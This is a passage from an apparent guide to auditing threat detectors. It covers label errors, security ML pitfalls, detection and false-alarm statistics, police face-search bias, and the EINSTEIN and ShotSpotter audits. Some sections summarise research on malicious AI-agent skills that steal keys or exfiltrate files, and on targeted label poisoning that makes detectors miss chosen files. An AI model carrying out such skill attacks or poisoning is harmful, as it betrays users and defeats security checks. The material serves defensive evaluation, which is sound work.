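A further experiment separated the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. The researchers gave about 55% of samples random wrong names, matching the rate at which Kaspersky's labels conflicted with the experts'. One classifier still reached 81% accuracy, but this fell to 54% when the errors followed the pattern of Kaspersky's mistakes at the same rate. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas a model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were correct. These results concern family names, not the choice between malicious and harmless, but the same mechanism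 should apply wherever engines consistently make the same mistakes.

Requiring agreement can also throw away real threats, because scanners may look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an AI agent. Of the skills that got any flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, so a rule that required two to agree would have discarded those flags. VirusTotal mostly found malicious code, while a scanner called SkillSpector looked for risky instructions and permissions. Of the 206 skills that the registry's final automated review called malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. The researchers published each scanner's result alongside the final verdict and called their labels "silver", meaning that a machine assigned them and no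 human confirmed them.

### Ten pitfalls in security research

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common faults, including weak labels, in 30 published papers. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. The papers came from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, and their subjects include malware, network intrusion, online scams and software vulnerabilities.

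| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system will meet in use |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong, or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training draws on information that would not be available in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model separates the classes by something unrelated to the threat |
| Biased parameter selection | Developers tune settings or the threshold on the test data |
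| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with simpler methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen figures hide errors that matter in use |
| Base rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare threats are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests under realistic conditions or discusses the limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself |

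Two reviewers read each paper, a third helped settle disputes, and they gave papers the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The researchers contacted 135 authors, and 49 replied. All 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings.

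The 30 papers describe research prototypes, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial products. Vendors may have better data than academics, but they also have more reason to present flattering results, and leading conferences rarely review their tests.

### How much the pitfalls inflate results

To measure sampling bias, Arp and colleagues built two sets of Android apps. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play, but the 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese app stores in the first set and from Google Play in the second. A classifier that used a well-known set of features detected 96.4% of the malware in the first set but only 84.6% in the second. With another set of features, detection fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so the classifier had partly learned to tell the stores apart. The first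 classifier's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most of the apps were harmless, so a buyer who saw only that figure would hardly have noticed the problem.

Data snooping is often called leakage, because information from the test set leaks into training. For example, many text classifiers give rare words more weight than common ones. If the developers of a mail filter calculate those weights from all their mail and then set some aside for testing, the test messages have already influenced the model. They should set the test mail aside first and calculate the weights from the rest. Training on files newer than the test files is also leakage.

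Arp and colleagues include the removal of uncertain samples in their checklist for leakage and advise against removing them from test data. Filtering out apps that too few antivirus engines detect makes the test easier than real use. By that standard, the main test set of Joyce and colleagues is too easy, although their separate set of initially undetected malware partly compensates. An auditor should ask how many samples the developers discarded and run the model on those too if they are still available.

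The clearest case of a spurious correlation comes from software that identifies programmers by their coding style. The test data were entries to a programming competition, and many entrants had pasted the same personal template into every entry, including code they never used. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% or 7% below the original. The second result is the better measure of how much the templates had inflated the original accuracy, because the retrained models could not rely on them.

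Comparison with a simple method can expose such shortcuts. One intrusion detector calculated 115 features for each network packet and fed them to a collection of neural networks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 88.2% of the malicious packets in a simulated attack. A rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window detected 99.6%. In the recording, normal activity appeared to stop when the attack began, so almost any method would have noticed the change. This recording therefore could not show whether the complicated detector was any better, and the result does not mean that counting packets is a good defence. The auditor can run a similar test in an afternoon by training a very simple model on facts that should not matter, such as file size or the supplier's name. If it does almost as well as the product, the data probably contain a shortcut.

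### What later datasets add

Researchers seem to have become more careful about labels in the newer datasets, as the expert reports behind AndroTruth and the 18,622 doubtful Mac files show, but sampling bias remains severe. A model trained on an earlier dataset of about 102,000 Android apps had detected 89.3% of the malware in an ordinary test on apps from that dataset. When Bragança and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset, using only the features it shares with MH-1M, and tested it on MH-1M, it detected only 24.5% of the malware. A model trained on MH-1M detected 93.4% of the malware in the smaller dataset. The researchers attribute the difference to MH-1M's size and variety. An auditor would want to check whether the two datasets have apps in common before relying on the 93.4%.

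It is less clear how well automatic cleaning repairs bad labels. Arp and colleagues reversed 9.7% of the labels in an Android training set and applied an existing cleaning method, which flagged 84% of the wrong labels and only 0.2% of the correct ones. But those errors were random, and the later results on family names suggest that real errors are not. A method that looks for labels inconsistent with the rest of the data will have trouble detecting a mistake that the engines make consistently. A vendor that relies on such a method should test it against labels from human analysts.

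### Poisoning

Errors in the training data or labels can also be deliberate. An attacker might poison the data or labels so that a detector ignores one malicious program, or blocks a competitor's legitimate one, but otherwise behaves normally.

Lineage records help most when somebody changes the data after collection. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain can change what later users download. The NSA estimates that controlling enough of one such dataset to poison it would cost about $60. If the compilers recorded a hash for each item, a changed item will no longer match its hash, and developers can discard it. Records can also show that hundreds of samples came from one new account within a few days, or that a label was changed just before training with no analyst named.

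Hashes, signatures and logs help much less if a sample arrives with the wrong label, because they will all be in order. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) examined this risk for malware detectors that learn from antivirus labels. In controlled experiments, the researchers chose files that they wanted detectors to misjudge. For each file, they added mislabelled samples amounting to well under 0.1% of the training data, and the detectors then misjudged most of the chosen files. The researchers could make malware pass as harmless and harmless software look malicious. Overall test scores barely moved, and existing defences gave only limited protection.

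The random sample of 300 would probably miss an attack aimed at a single file. If one training sample in 1,000 is poisoned, there is about a 26% chance that the 300 include a poisoned one. The auditor would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance, and an analyst would still have to recognise the bad label. A better approach is to look first at samples from unknown submitters and at near-identical files with opposite labels. Opposite labels are only a lead, since the Mac dataset shows that engines often disagree about near-identical files when nobody has tampered with the data.

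Monitoring the live model may not reveal the attack either. NSA suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance usually point to changing inputs, and abrupt ones to an attack. That may hold for crude poisoning, but Yang and colleagues show that a targeted attack can leave overall performance almost unchanged.

### When a vendor withholds the data

Commercial vendors often refuse to hand over their training data. They may have promised customers confidentiality, their suppliers may forbid sharing it, and an attacker could learn from it. The auditor can still ask to do the lineage check on the vendor's premises, choosing the sample numbers and watching staff trace them. To look for overlap, the auditor can compare hashes of the vendor's training files with those of a private test set. This finds only exact copies and misses any training file the vendor leaves off the list. Using test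 files first seen after the vendor finished collecting its training data also helps, though some may still be variants of older files.

If the vendor refuses all access to its training data and labels, the auditor can still test the model on independent samples and draw a conclusion about similar inputs. Good results don't show that the vendor had the right to use its data, that the labels were accurate or that nobody poisoned the training set. A model could pass a test on 10,000 files and still fail to detect the one program that an attacker had trained it to miss. The auditor should report the refusal as a limitation of scope and give no opinion on the training data. A buyer may reasonably prefer a vendor that allows the check, although refusal is not evidence that the data are bad.

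Some vendors offer a written assurance instead. NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certification that a supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certification considerably, because a vendor that never checked its data could sign it truthfully. In the same guidance, NSA more usefully suggests that suppliers describe how they filter their data and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filtering works. An auditor can assess that evidence without seeing the full dataset.

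### Standards for documenting datasets

The main formal standards are the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1, available in Europe as CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025), gives an overview and the terminology. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2024) provides measures of data quality and guidance on reporting them. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and Part 4 describes the process, including how organisations can arrange the labelling of training data. Part 5 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is for boards and other governing bodies that oversee this work.

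Researchers also use shorter formats, several of which Koc and colleagues mention. Datasheets and data statements describe a dataset's origin, contents and limits, and model cards describe a trained model. A vendor can usually publish these documents without exposing the data.

All of these are general. The ISO/IEC series covers any kind of analytics or machine learning, so an organisation presumably has to set its own acceptable share of wrong labels for a malware dataset. A vendor could write "labels from VirusTotal" in a datasheet and leave out most of what matters. For a malware detector, the auditor should ask for the cut-off, the date of each scan, the separate engine results, the number of doubtful files and what happened to them, and the error rate in a random sample checked by human analysts.

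## Measuring detection and false alarms independently

Once the auditor knows how far to trust the labels, they can measure the model. The developer will normally have a detection rate and a false alarm rate already. The auditor needs to find out whether those rates hold on data the developer did not choose.

### Repeating the developer's test

A sensible first step is to rerun the developer's own test on the same files. If the developer claims 95% detection and the rerun gives 91%, something undocumented differs, perhaps the threshold or the feature code, and the auditor should find it before going further. If the rerun gives 95% but a test on new attacks gives 80%, the developer probably tested on easy or familiar attacks.

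The new test then goes roughly like this:

1. Copy the live configuration, including the threshold, feature code and allowlist, and record the hashes.
2. Write down the pass mark, the sample sizes, the types of threat to report separately and the rules for excluding samples, before anyone sees a score.
3. Draw harmless inputs at random from recent live traffic, and have analysts check some of them for unnoticed attacks.
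4. Collect threats from sources the developer did not use, such as other organisations' incidents, decoy mailboxes, or attacks that testers write themselves. The product's own alerts are a poor source because they contain only attacks that it caught.
5. Run each input once through the whole product. If the product times out or cannot read a file, record what it does next, which is often to let the file through.
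6. Report the counts as well as the percentages.

The threshold must stay fixed throughout the measurement. A developer who tries fifty thresholds on the test files and reports the best pair of rates has partly fitted the threshold to chance features of those files, which Arp and colleagues list as a pitfall. The chosen threshold may also produce different rates on a customer's traffic.

Some apparent misses and false alarms will turn out to be labelling errors. If analysts recheck only these, every correction improves the product's score, so they should also recheck a random sample of the results that looked right.

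The auditor should also run a simple method on the same files for comparison. In a case that Arp and colleagues re-examined, a neural network found 81.8% of vulnerable pieces of code at a 2.9% false alarm rate. A basic linear model about an eighteenth of the size found 96.3%. For a commercial product, the obvious comparisons are the rules it replaced and its previous version.

When two detectors run on the same attacks, only the attacks that one catches and the other misses help show which is better. Suppose the new version catches 20 attacks that the old one missed, and misses 8 that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3.6% of the time, so the new version is probably better.

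### Precision when attacks are rare

The auditor can calculate how far precision falls when threats are rare. Call the base rate (the share of all inputs that are threats) *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*. Real threats that raise an alert make up *b* × *d* of all inputs, and harmless inputs that raise one make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is therefore:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

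Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day, it catches 95 attacks and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless events. Precision is 95 / 1,095, or just under 9%, so about eleven of every twelve alerts are false.

Better detection would hardly improve precision, since even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of only 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise precision to 49%. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection in 1999, concluding that the limiting factor for such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms.

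Nobody knows the number of attacks in advance, so the auditor should give precision for a range of base rates. With the rates above, precision is about 1% if there are 10 attacks per million events and 49% if there are 1,000.

Live face recognition is an extreme case because hardly anyone who walks past the camera is on the watchlist. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a police trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. That false alarm rate, about 2 in a million, is very low, but no arrests came directly from the system. The detection rate can't be calculated because the figures don't include how many wanted people walked past.

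### How many samples a claim needs

Suppose a vendor claims a false alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, and the auditor runs harmless samples without seeing a false alarm. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of no false alarms in *n* samples would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 samples. An auditor who sees no false alarms in 30,000 samples can therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, zero events in *n* samples supports a rate below 3/*n* at that confidence level. Testing 1,000 files without a false alarm supports only a rate below 0.3%, which would allow 3,000 false alarms a day in the example above.

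A test of 30,000 samples can also fail good products. A model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms. With 200,000 samples, the auditor could accept up to 12 false alarms and still support the claim, and the same model would pass about 79% of the time. Harmless samples are usually easy enough to collect for a test of this size.

Attacks are harder to collect. If a detector catches 48 of 50, its measured rate is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 99.5%. A detector whose true rate was at the lower end would catch 48 or more only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would catch 48 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Catching 480 of 500 would narrow the interval to roughly 94% to 97.5%. A vendor whose product catches 48 of 50 attacks therefore can't show that it beats a rival that catches 45 of 50 on a different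 set.

All these calculations assume that the samples are independent draws from the inputs the auditor cares about. Fifty phishing emails from one campaign may provide little more evidence than one email, because a filter that catches the first will probably catch the rest. Increasing the sample size also doesn't correct bias in how the samples are chosen.

### Results by type of threat

A single detection rate is an average over the attacks in the test, so the mix of attacks can determine the score. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, showed how large this effect can be for scanners that check add-on skills for AI agents. They collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published. They also had a language model write thousands more, covering 108 combinations of attack method, behaviour and hiding place, and kept the 3,214 that showed evidence of the attack in a monitored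 test run. Another 27 samples from existing tools' test suites brought the total to 3,944 malicious skills. The harmless set was 4,000 popular skills.

VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the published malicious skills, but its results varied widely across the four most common behaviours. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Behaviour | Published samples | Caught by VirusTotal | Range |
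|---|---|---|---|
| Installing malware | 609 | 99.3% | 98–99.8% |
| Stealing passwords and keys | 33 | 9.1% | 2–24% |
| Sending files to the attacker | 18 | 16.7% | 4–41% |
| Gaining extra system privileges | 15 | 6.7% | 0.2–32% |

The last three groups are small, and two accounts had published 81% of all the samples, so the true ranges are wider than those in the table. Even so, the gap is far too big to be due to chance. VirusTotal scored 87.9% because 87% of the published skills installed malware. If the four behaviours had been equally common, it would have scored 33%.

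On the full benchmark, VirusTotal caught only 21.6%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the mix of attacks, since few of the published skills work through instructions alone. The novelty of the generated skills probably matters too. VirusTotal's detection rate for malware installation fell from 99.3% on the published skills to 73.3% on the full benchmark, which implies that it caught almost none of the roughly 220 generated skills in that category. Antivirus engines may have recognised a known campaign rather than the behaviour. An auditor could separate the two effects by testing new examples of a behaviour that the product already detects well.

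The 87.9% is a fair measure of performance against attacks that were already known, and the low rates in the table are a warning to a buyer about what could come next. The auditor should set a pass mark for each type of threat. If the report also needs a single total, the auditor should choose the weights beforehand and print them beside it.

On the same benchmark, the best scanner, Sentry's in its full mode, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Its precision was as high as 80.5% only because half the test skills were malicious. Guo and colleagues cite a count by the security company Snyk of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills in one marketplace. At that base rate, the scanner's precision would be under 8%.

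### Why accuracy and ROC curves mislead

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the example with 100 attacks among a million events, the detector makes 1,005 mistakes a day and is 99.9% accurate. A program that never raises an alert makes only 100 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.99%.

Practitioners sometimes still state requirements in terms of accuracy. *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, a 2022 comment on a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, sets 99.99% accuracy as the minimum for a deployable malware model, because otherwise false alarms overwhelm the analysts. The concern is sound, but a program that never raises an alert would meet that requirement when malware is rare enough. A maximum false alarm rate and a minimum detection rate would express the requirement better.

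A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. For the malware classifier of Joyce and colleagues, it is about 0.997.

The curve is the same whether one input in two is an attack or one in 10,000, because neither of its axes depends on the base rate. The area under the curve also includes thresholds that nobody would use. A team that can handle 1,000 false alarms per million events needs only the leftmost thousandth of the graph. The neural network and the linear model for finding vulnerable code had almost equal areas, 0.984 and 0.986, although one found 82% of the vulnerabilities and the other 96% at the same false alarm rate.

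Arp and colleagues suggest cutting off the curve at the highest tolerable false alarm rate, or plotting precision against the detection rate instead. Before making the second plot, the auditor should recalculate precision for the live base rate.

Another common summary, the F1 score, is an average of precision and detection rate that is pulled towards the lower of the two. It can badly mislead when half the test inputs are threats. In MalSkillBench, a tool called Attention Tracker got an F1 of 66.4% by flagging every skill, malicious or harmless, which makes it useless as a detector. VirusTotal got only 35.5%, but it gave just four false alarms in 4,000, so it could at least serve as a first filter.

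### Setting the threshold by cost

The best threshold for an organisation depends on how much a miss costs it compared with a false alarm. Suppose a detector offers three settings, the system handles a million events a day, 100 of them attacks, and each false alarm costs £10 of an analyst's time.

| Setting | Misses a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost if a miss costs £500 | £5,000 | £50,000 |
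|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (98% detection, 0.5% false alarms) | 2 | 5,000 | £51,000 | £60,000 | £150,000 |
| Middle (95%, 0.1%) | 5 | 1,000 | £12,500 | £35,000 | £260,000 |
| High threshold (80%, 0.01%) | 20 | 100 | £11,000 | £101,000 | £1,001,000 |

Each setting is the cheapest in one of the three cost columns. An organisation that keeps the vendor's default is relying on someone else's estimate of these costs, or on a setting chosen without any estimate.

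Raising an alert on an input is worthwhile if the probability of a threat exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed threat. If a false alarm costs £10 and a missed threat costs £5,000, that threshold is about 1 in 500, so a precision of 9% may be acceptable. An organisation can apply this rule directly only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities at its own base rate, and many models' scores are not.

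The calculation also assumes that someone reads the alerts. At five minutes per alert, the middle setting produces 91 hours of work a day. If the team has 40 hours a day, more than half the alerts go unread, and any attacks among them are missed even though the model flagged them. Since false alarms do more harm when the software blocks automatically, one model may need separate thresholds for alerting and blocking.

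The auditor can ask who estimated the harm from errors, when they did so, and whether the threshold follows from those estimates. A harder problem arises when the people who choose the threshold are not the ones who are harmed by its errors.

### Error rates by group: the UK police face search

When a classifier classifies people, an acceptable overall error rate can hide a high rate for one group. Photo searches by British police are a well-documented example. Officers can compare a photo of an unknown person, usually from a security camera or phone, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 such searches a month.

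The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the search algorithm, made by Cognitec, using photos of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, plus about 180,000 custody photos divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. The person searched for was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914. A false match in the table is a search for an absent person that returned somebody.

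| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

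Splitting the results by ethnicity alone would have hidden much of this. At 0.80, the false match rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5%, but nearly all the errors involved women.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The difference is clearly large, but the exact multiple is very uncertain. The rate for white women, 0.1%, has a standard error of 0.1 points, so it rests on very few false matches. The test's 3,914 searches also provided less information than the same number of independent searches would. If the searches were independent, the standard error of the overall 2.7% rate would be about 0.26 points, but the laboratory gives 0.5, presumably because each person appeared in several photos.

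Under one of the laboratory's criteria, a system is equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. An auditor should be wary of this criterion because it is easier to meet in a smaller test. At 0.85, the gap between 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women was not significant in a test with 60 Black women, but the same gap might well have been significant with 600. Setting the largest acceptable gap in advance and requiring the whole confidence interval to fall below it would be safer. The same caution applies to the replacement algorithm, from Idemia, which has accurate settings with "no significant demographic variation" according to the Home Office's *Summary* of that test (2025).

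The test was also easier than police work in some respects. Its photos were mostly sharp and well posed, and its database was about a hundredth the size of the real one. The more faces a search compares, the more likely it is to find a wrong one above the threshold. If the comparisons were independent, a false match rate of 0.2% against 180,000 photos would become nearly 20% against 19 million. That calculation is rough, but it shows why an auditor should test with a database of realistic size.

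Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the change a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the stricter threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

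Both percentages mix correct matches with false ones, so the auditor cannot tell from that fall how many useful leads the police lost. The auditor would also need to know how many of the lost matches were correct. Investigators lost leads under the stricter threshold, while people with custody photos ran a greater risk of becoming suspects by mistake under the looser one.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the correct person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else.

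Who is exposed to false matches also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if each demographic group's share of searches matched its share of arrests. Black women were about 1% of the people arrested but 9% of the top false matches, while white men were 69% of the people arrested and 29% of those matches. The recalculation changed the mix of searches but kept the database evenly balanced, so the real proportions will differ.

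A trained operator and an investigator are both supposed to check each possible match the algorithm returns, but the laboratory did not test how well they do it. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But a police inspectorate report a year later found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and that some made too few further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the findings from the Guardian. An auditor could also measure this stage by giving operators candidate lists with known answers and counting how many false matches they accept for each group.

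## Checking alerts and missed attacks in live use

Unlike test files, live inputs do not come with known answers. Analysts investigate the inputs that raise an alert and rarely look at the rest, so an organisation's case files contain its detector's hits and false alarms but few of its misses. Suppose a company confirmed 300 attacks from alerts last quarter, and employees reported another 15 that the detector had missed. Based on the case files, the detection rate is 300 / 315, or 95%. If a further 185 attacks went unnoticed, the true rate is 60%.

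The same gap can damage the model if developers retrain it on the case files and label everything else harmless, because it then learns to keep passing the attacks it missed. An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the alert queue, such as planted test threats, a random sample of inputs that raised no alert, or events discovered later.

### Planting known threats

In a planted test, the auditor sends threats through the live system and counts the alerts. For a mail filter, these might be recent phishing messages whose links now lead to a harmless page. For live face recognition, volunteers whose photos are on the watchlist could walk past the camera at recorded times. This test would give the detection rate missing from the London rail trial.

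Because the auditor knows the right answers, a planted test can check the analysts as well as the model. If 90 of 100 planted messages raise an alert and analysts act on 70 of them, the model's detection rate is 90% and the whole system's is 70%. The analysts should not know when a test is coming, but someone senior must, or the team might shut down a server over a test message. Each test item needs a tag so staff can remove it later and keep it out of the training data.

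Planting test attacks takes preparation and risks disruption. The main weakness is that testers plant only the attacks they think of. In the invented example of the phishing filter that could not read QR codes, testers who planted older kinds of phishing in June would have measured a detection rate of about 96%. An alert on the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus makers have agreed to detect, shows little more than that the scanner is switched on.

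### Sampling inputs that raised no alert

Random sampling can find attacks that nobody thought to plant. Suppose 1,000,000 inputs raised no alert, and analysts find 2 threats in a random sample of 10,000 of them. That is 1 in 5,000, which implies about 200 missed threats in the whole million. If analysts also confirmed 300 alerts as real threats, the estimated detection rate is 300 / 500, or 60%.

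But an estimate based on two threats is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the number of misses is roughly 24 to 722, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 29% to 93%. The table shows what we could conclude from other results.

| Inputs checked | Threats found | Estimated misses (95% range) | Detection rate (95% range) | Work at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 (0–369) | 100% (45–100%) | 833 hours |
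| 10,000 | 2 | 200 (24–722) | 60% (29–93%) | 833 hours |
| 100,000 | 20 | 200 (122–309) | 60% (49–71%) | 8,333 hours |

Even if the sample contained no threats, the detection rate could still be 45%. Checking ten times as many inputs would give a useful answer, but it would take five people about a year.

The model's scores can make sampling more efficient, because misses often cluster just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the million inputs have scores in that band. The analysts could check 5,000 inputs from the band and 5,000 from the other 980,000. Each threat they find in the band then stands for 4 misses, and each one elsewhere stands for 196. Banks call the check just under the threshold "below-the-line testing", and it is a good way to decide whether to lower the threshold. An auditor who samples only that band will overlook any attack that the model scores as completely harmless,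 which may well include new kinds of attack.

If reviewers recognise only 80% of the threats they see, the true number of misses is a quarter higher than the estimate. The auditor can measure how many threats reviewers recognise by mixing known threats into the sample, and should hide the model's scores from them. Sampling also needs a legal basis, because reviewers read ordinary people's mail or payments. Five minutes is rarely enough to review a payment for money laundering, since a single payment may look normal until an investigator sees the rest of the account.

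### Waiting for later evidence

Some missed attacks come to light without any effort by the auditor. A cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it (a chargeback), or a breach investigation traces an intrusion back to one email. The auditor then checks how the detector classified that payment or email at the time and compares that with the outcome, which takes little work because others have already investigated. Bank supervisors call this comparison outcomes analysis.

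Live checks are subject to label delay, the time between a model's decision and reliable knowledge of whether it was right. Suppose a fraud model stops 80 of January's 100 fraudulent payments. By the end of February, customers have reported 8 of the 20 that got through, so the detection rate appears to be 80 / 88, or 91%. By June they have reported all 20, and the rate is 80%. A manager who compares January with May in June will probably think the model has improved, because many of the frauds it missed in May have not been reported yet. To avoid this, the auditor can calculate each month's detection rate after the same interval, for example 90 days after the month ends.

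Later evidence also over-represents attacks that somebody notices. Ransomware victims receive a ransom demand, but a spy who copies files may never be discovered. If the software blocks a payment, there can be no chargeback, so the bank learns that the payment was legitimate only if the customer complains. Some fraud teams let a small random share of flagged payments through to find out, and accept the losses, but doing the same with suspected malware would be reckless.

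### The EINSTEIN audit

*Information Security* (2016) is a public audit of EINSTEIN by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for the US Congress. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used EINSTEIN to monitor civilian agencies' internet traffic for intrusions. The system had 228 sensors and about 2,300 active signatures.

The auditors took 489 vulnerabilities published in 2014 for five common programs, including Flash and Java, and checked whether EINSTEIN had signatures for them. It had some coverage of 29, about 6%. They also looked at 12 threats from skilled and well-resourced attackers, and judged the coverage reasonable for eight and partial for four. These checks measure which threats the system could have recognised, but not which attacks it caught.

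The auditors then followed the alerts to five agencies. DHS had evidence of sending them 74 notifications in a year, but the agencies had records of only 56. They called 31 of these timely and useful and said 7 were false alarms. DHS had asked for feedback on 36 notifications and received it on 15, so it could hardly have calculated the precision of its alerts. Its official metrics covered the share of traffic monitored, the speed of notification and whether countermeasures engaged, but not the accuracy of detection.

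DHS accepted all nine recommendations. Its officials agreed with the vulnerability figures but said EINSTEIN was meant to stop state-backed attackers, and that agencies with their own detectors would probably catch the common attacks. GAO replied that the signatures did not fully cover the advanced threats either. FCW's *GAO report highlights Einstein shortcomings* (2016) also quotes DHS as saying that no single system is a "silver bullet".

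In late 2018, GAO's *Federal Information Security* found that the metrics still did not show accuracy. By 2019, GAO had closed all nine recommendations as implemented, but the only new metric it cites is the time DHS takes to aggregate and correlate detected events. That metric measures speed, so the closure is weak evidence that anyone had begun to measure the detection rate.

A senator's figures, reported by The Washington Times (2018), also allowed a crude check against later evidence. According to those figures, EINSTEIN had detected 379 of 39,171 incidents since April 2017, or about 1%. This rate probably understates the system's performance, because such totals tend to include lost laptops and misuse by staff, which no network sensor could detect. A fair calculation would count only incidents that involved traffic the sensors should have seen.

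The 6% figure does not apply to learned models, which have no list of signatures to check. An auditor would instead have to test the model with a working attack on each vulnerability. The questions about lost notifications, missing feedback and metrics apply unchanged to learned models.

### The ShotSpotter audit

ShotSpotter uses microphones to listen for gunfire. Software classifies each sound. A company employee then reviews the result, usually within a minute, and the company alerts the police if the reviewer thinks the sound was a gunshot. Its contract with the New York City Police Department (NYPD) required a performance rate of 90%, defined as alerts divided by the sum of alerts and known misses.

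Dividing alerts by the sum of alerts and known misses counts every alert as a hit, so false alarms raise the score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 known misses, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alarms from fireworks would have raised it to 90%.

In 2024, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* compared the company's scorecards with police records for eight sampled months. Officers had confirmed between 8% and 20% of the alerts as shootings. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122, judged 47 unfounded, and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm.

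The NYPD reasonably objected that the count relies only on evidence found at the scene, and that later events may confirm more shootings. Precision was 13% if none of the 771 unsettled alerts was a real shot, and 95% if all were. Nobody can narrow that range because the NYPD does not record later confirmations. It could start recording them, or measure missed shots directly by firing test rounds into a bullet trap at known times and places.

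The count of known misses is probably too low, because the police learn of them from emergency calls and patrols. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 33 had no emergency call. Some of the shots that the microphones missed will also have had no emergency call.

The formula also counts alerts whether or not the police confirmed a shooting, but counts misses only if they did. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 known misses, which gives a detection rate of 88%. The highest citywide share of alerts confirmed as shootings in the sample was 20%. If that share held in Manhattan, about 304 alerts were confirmed shootings, and the detection rate was about 59%. This estimate is rough because Manhattan's share may have differed.

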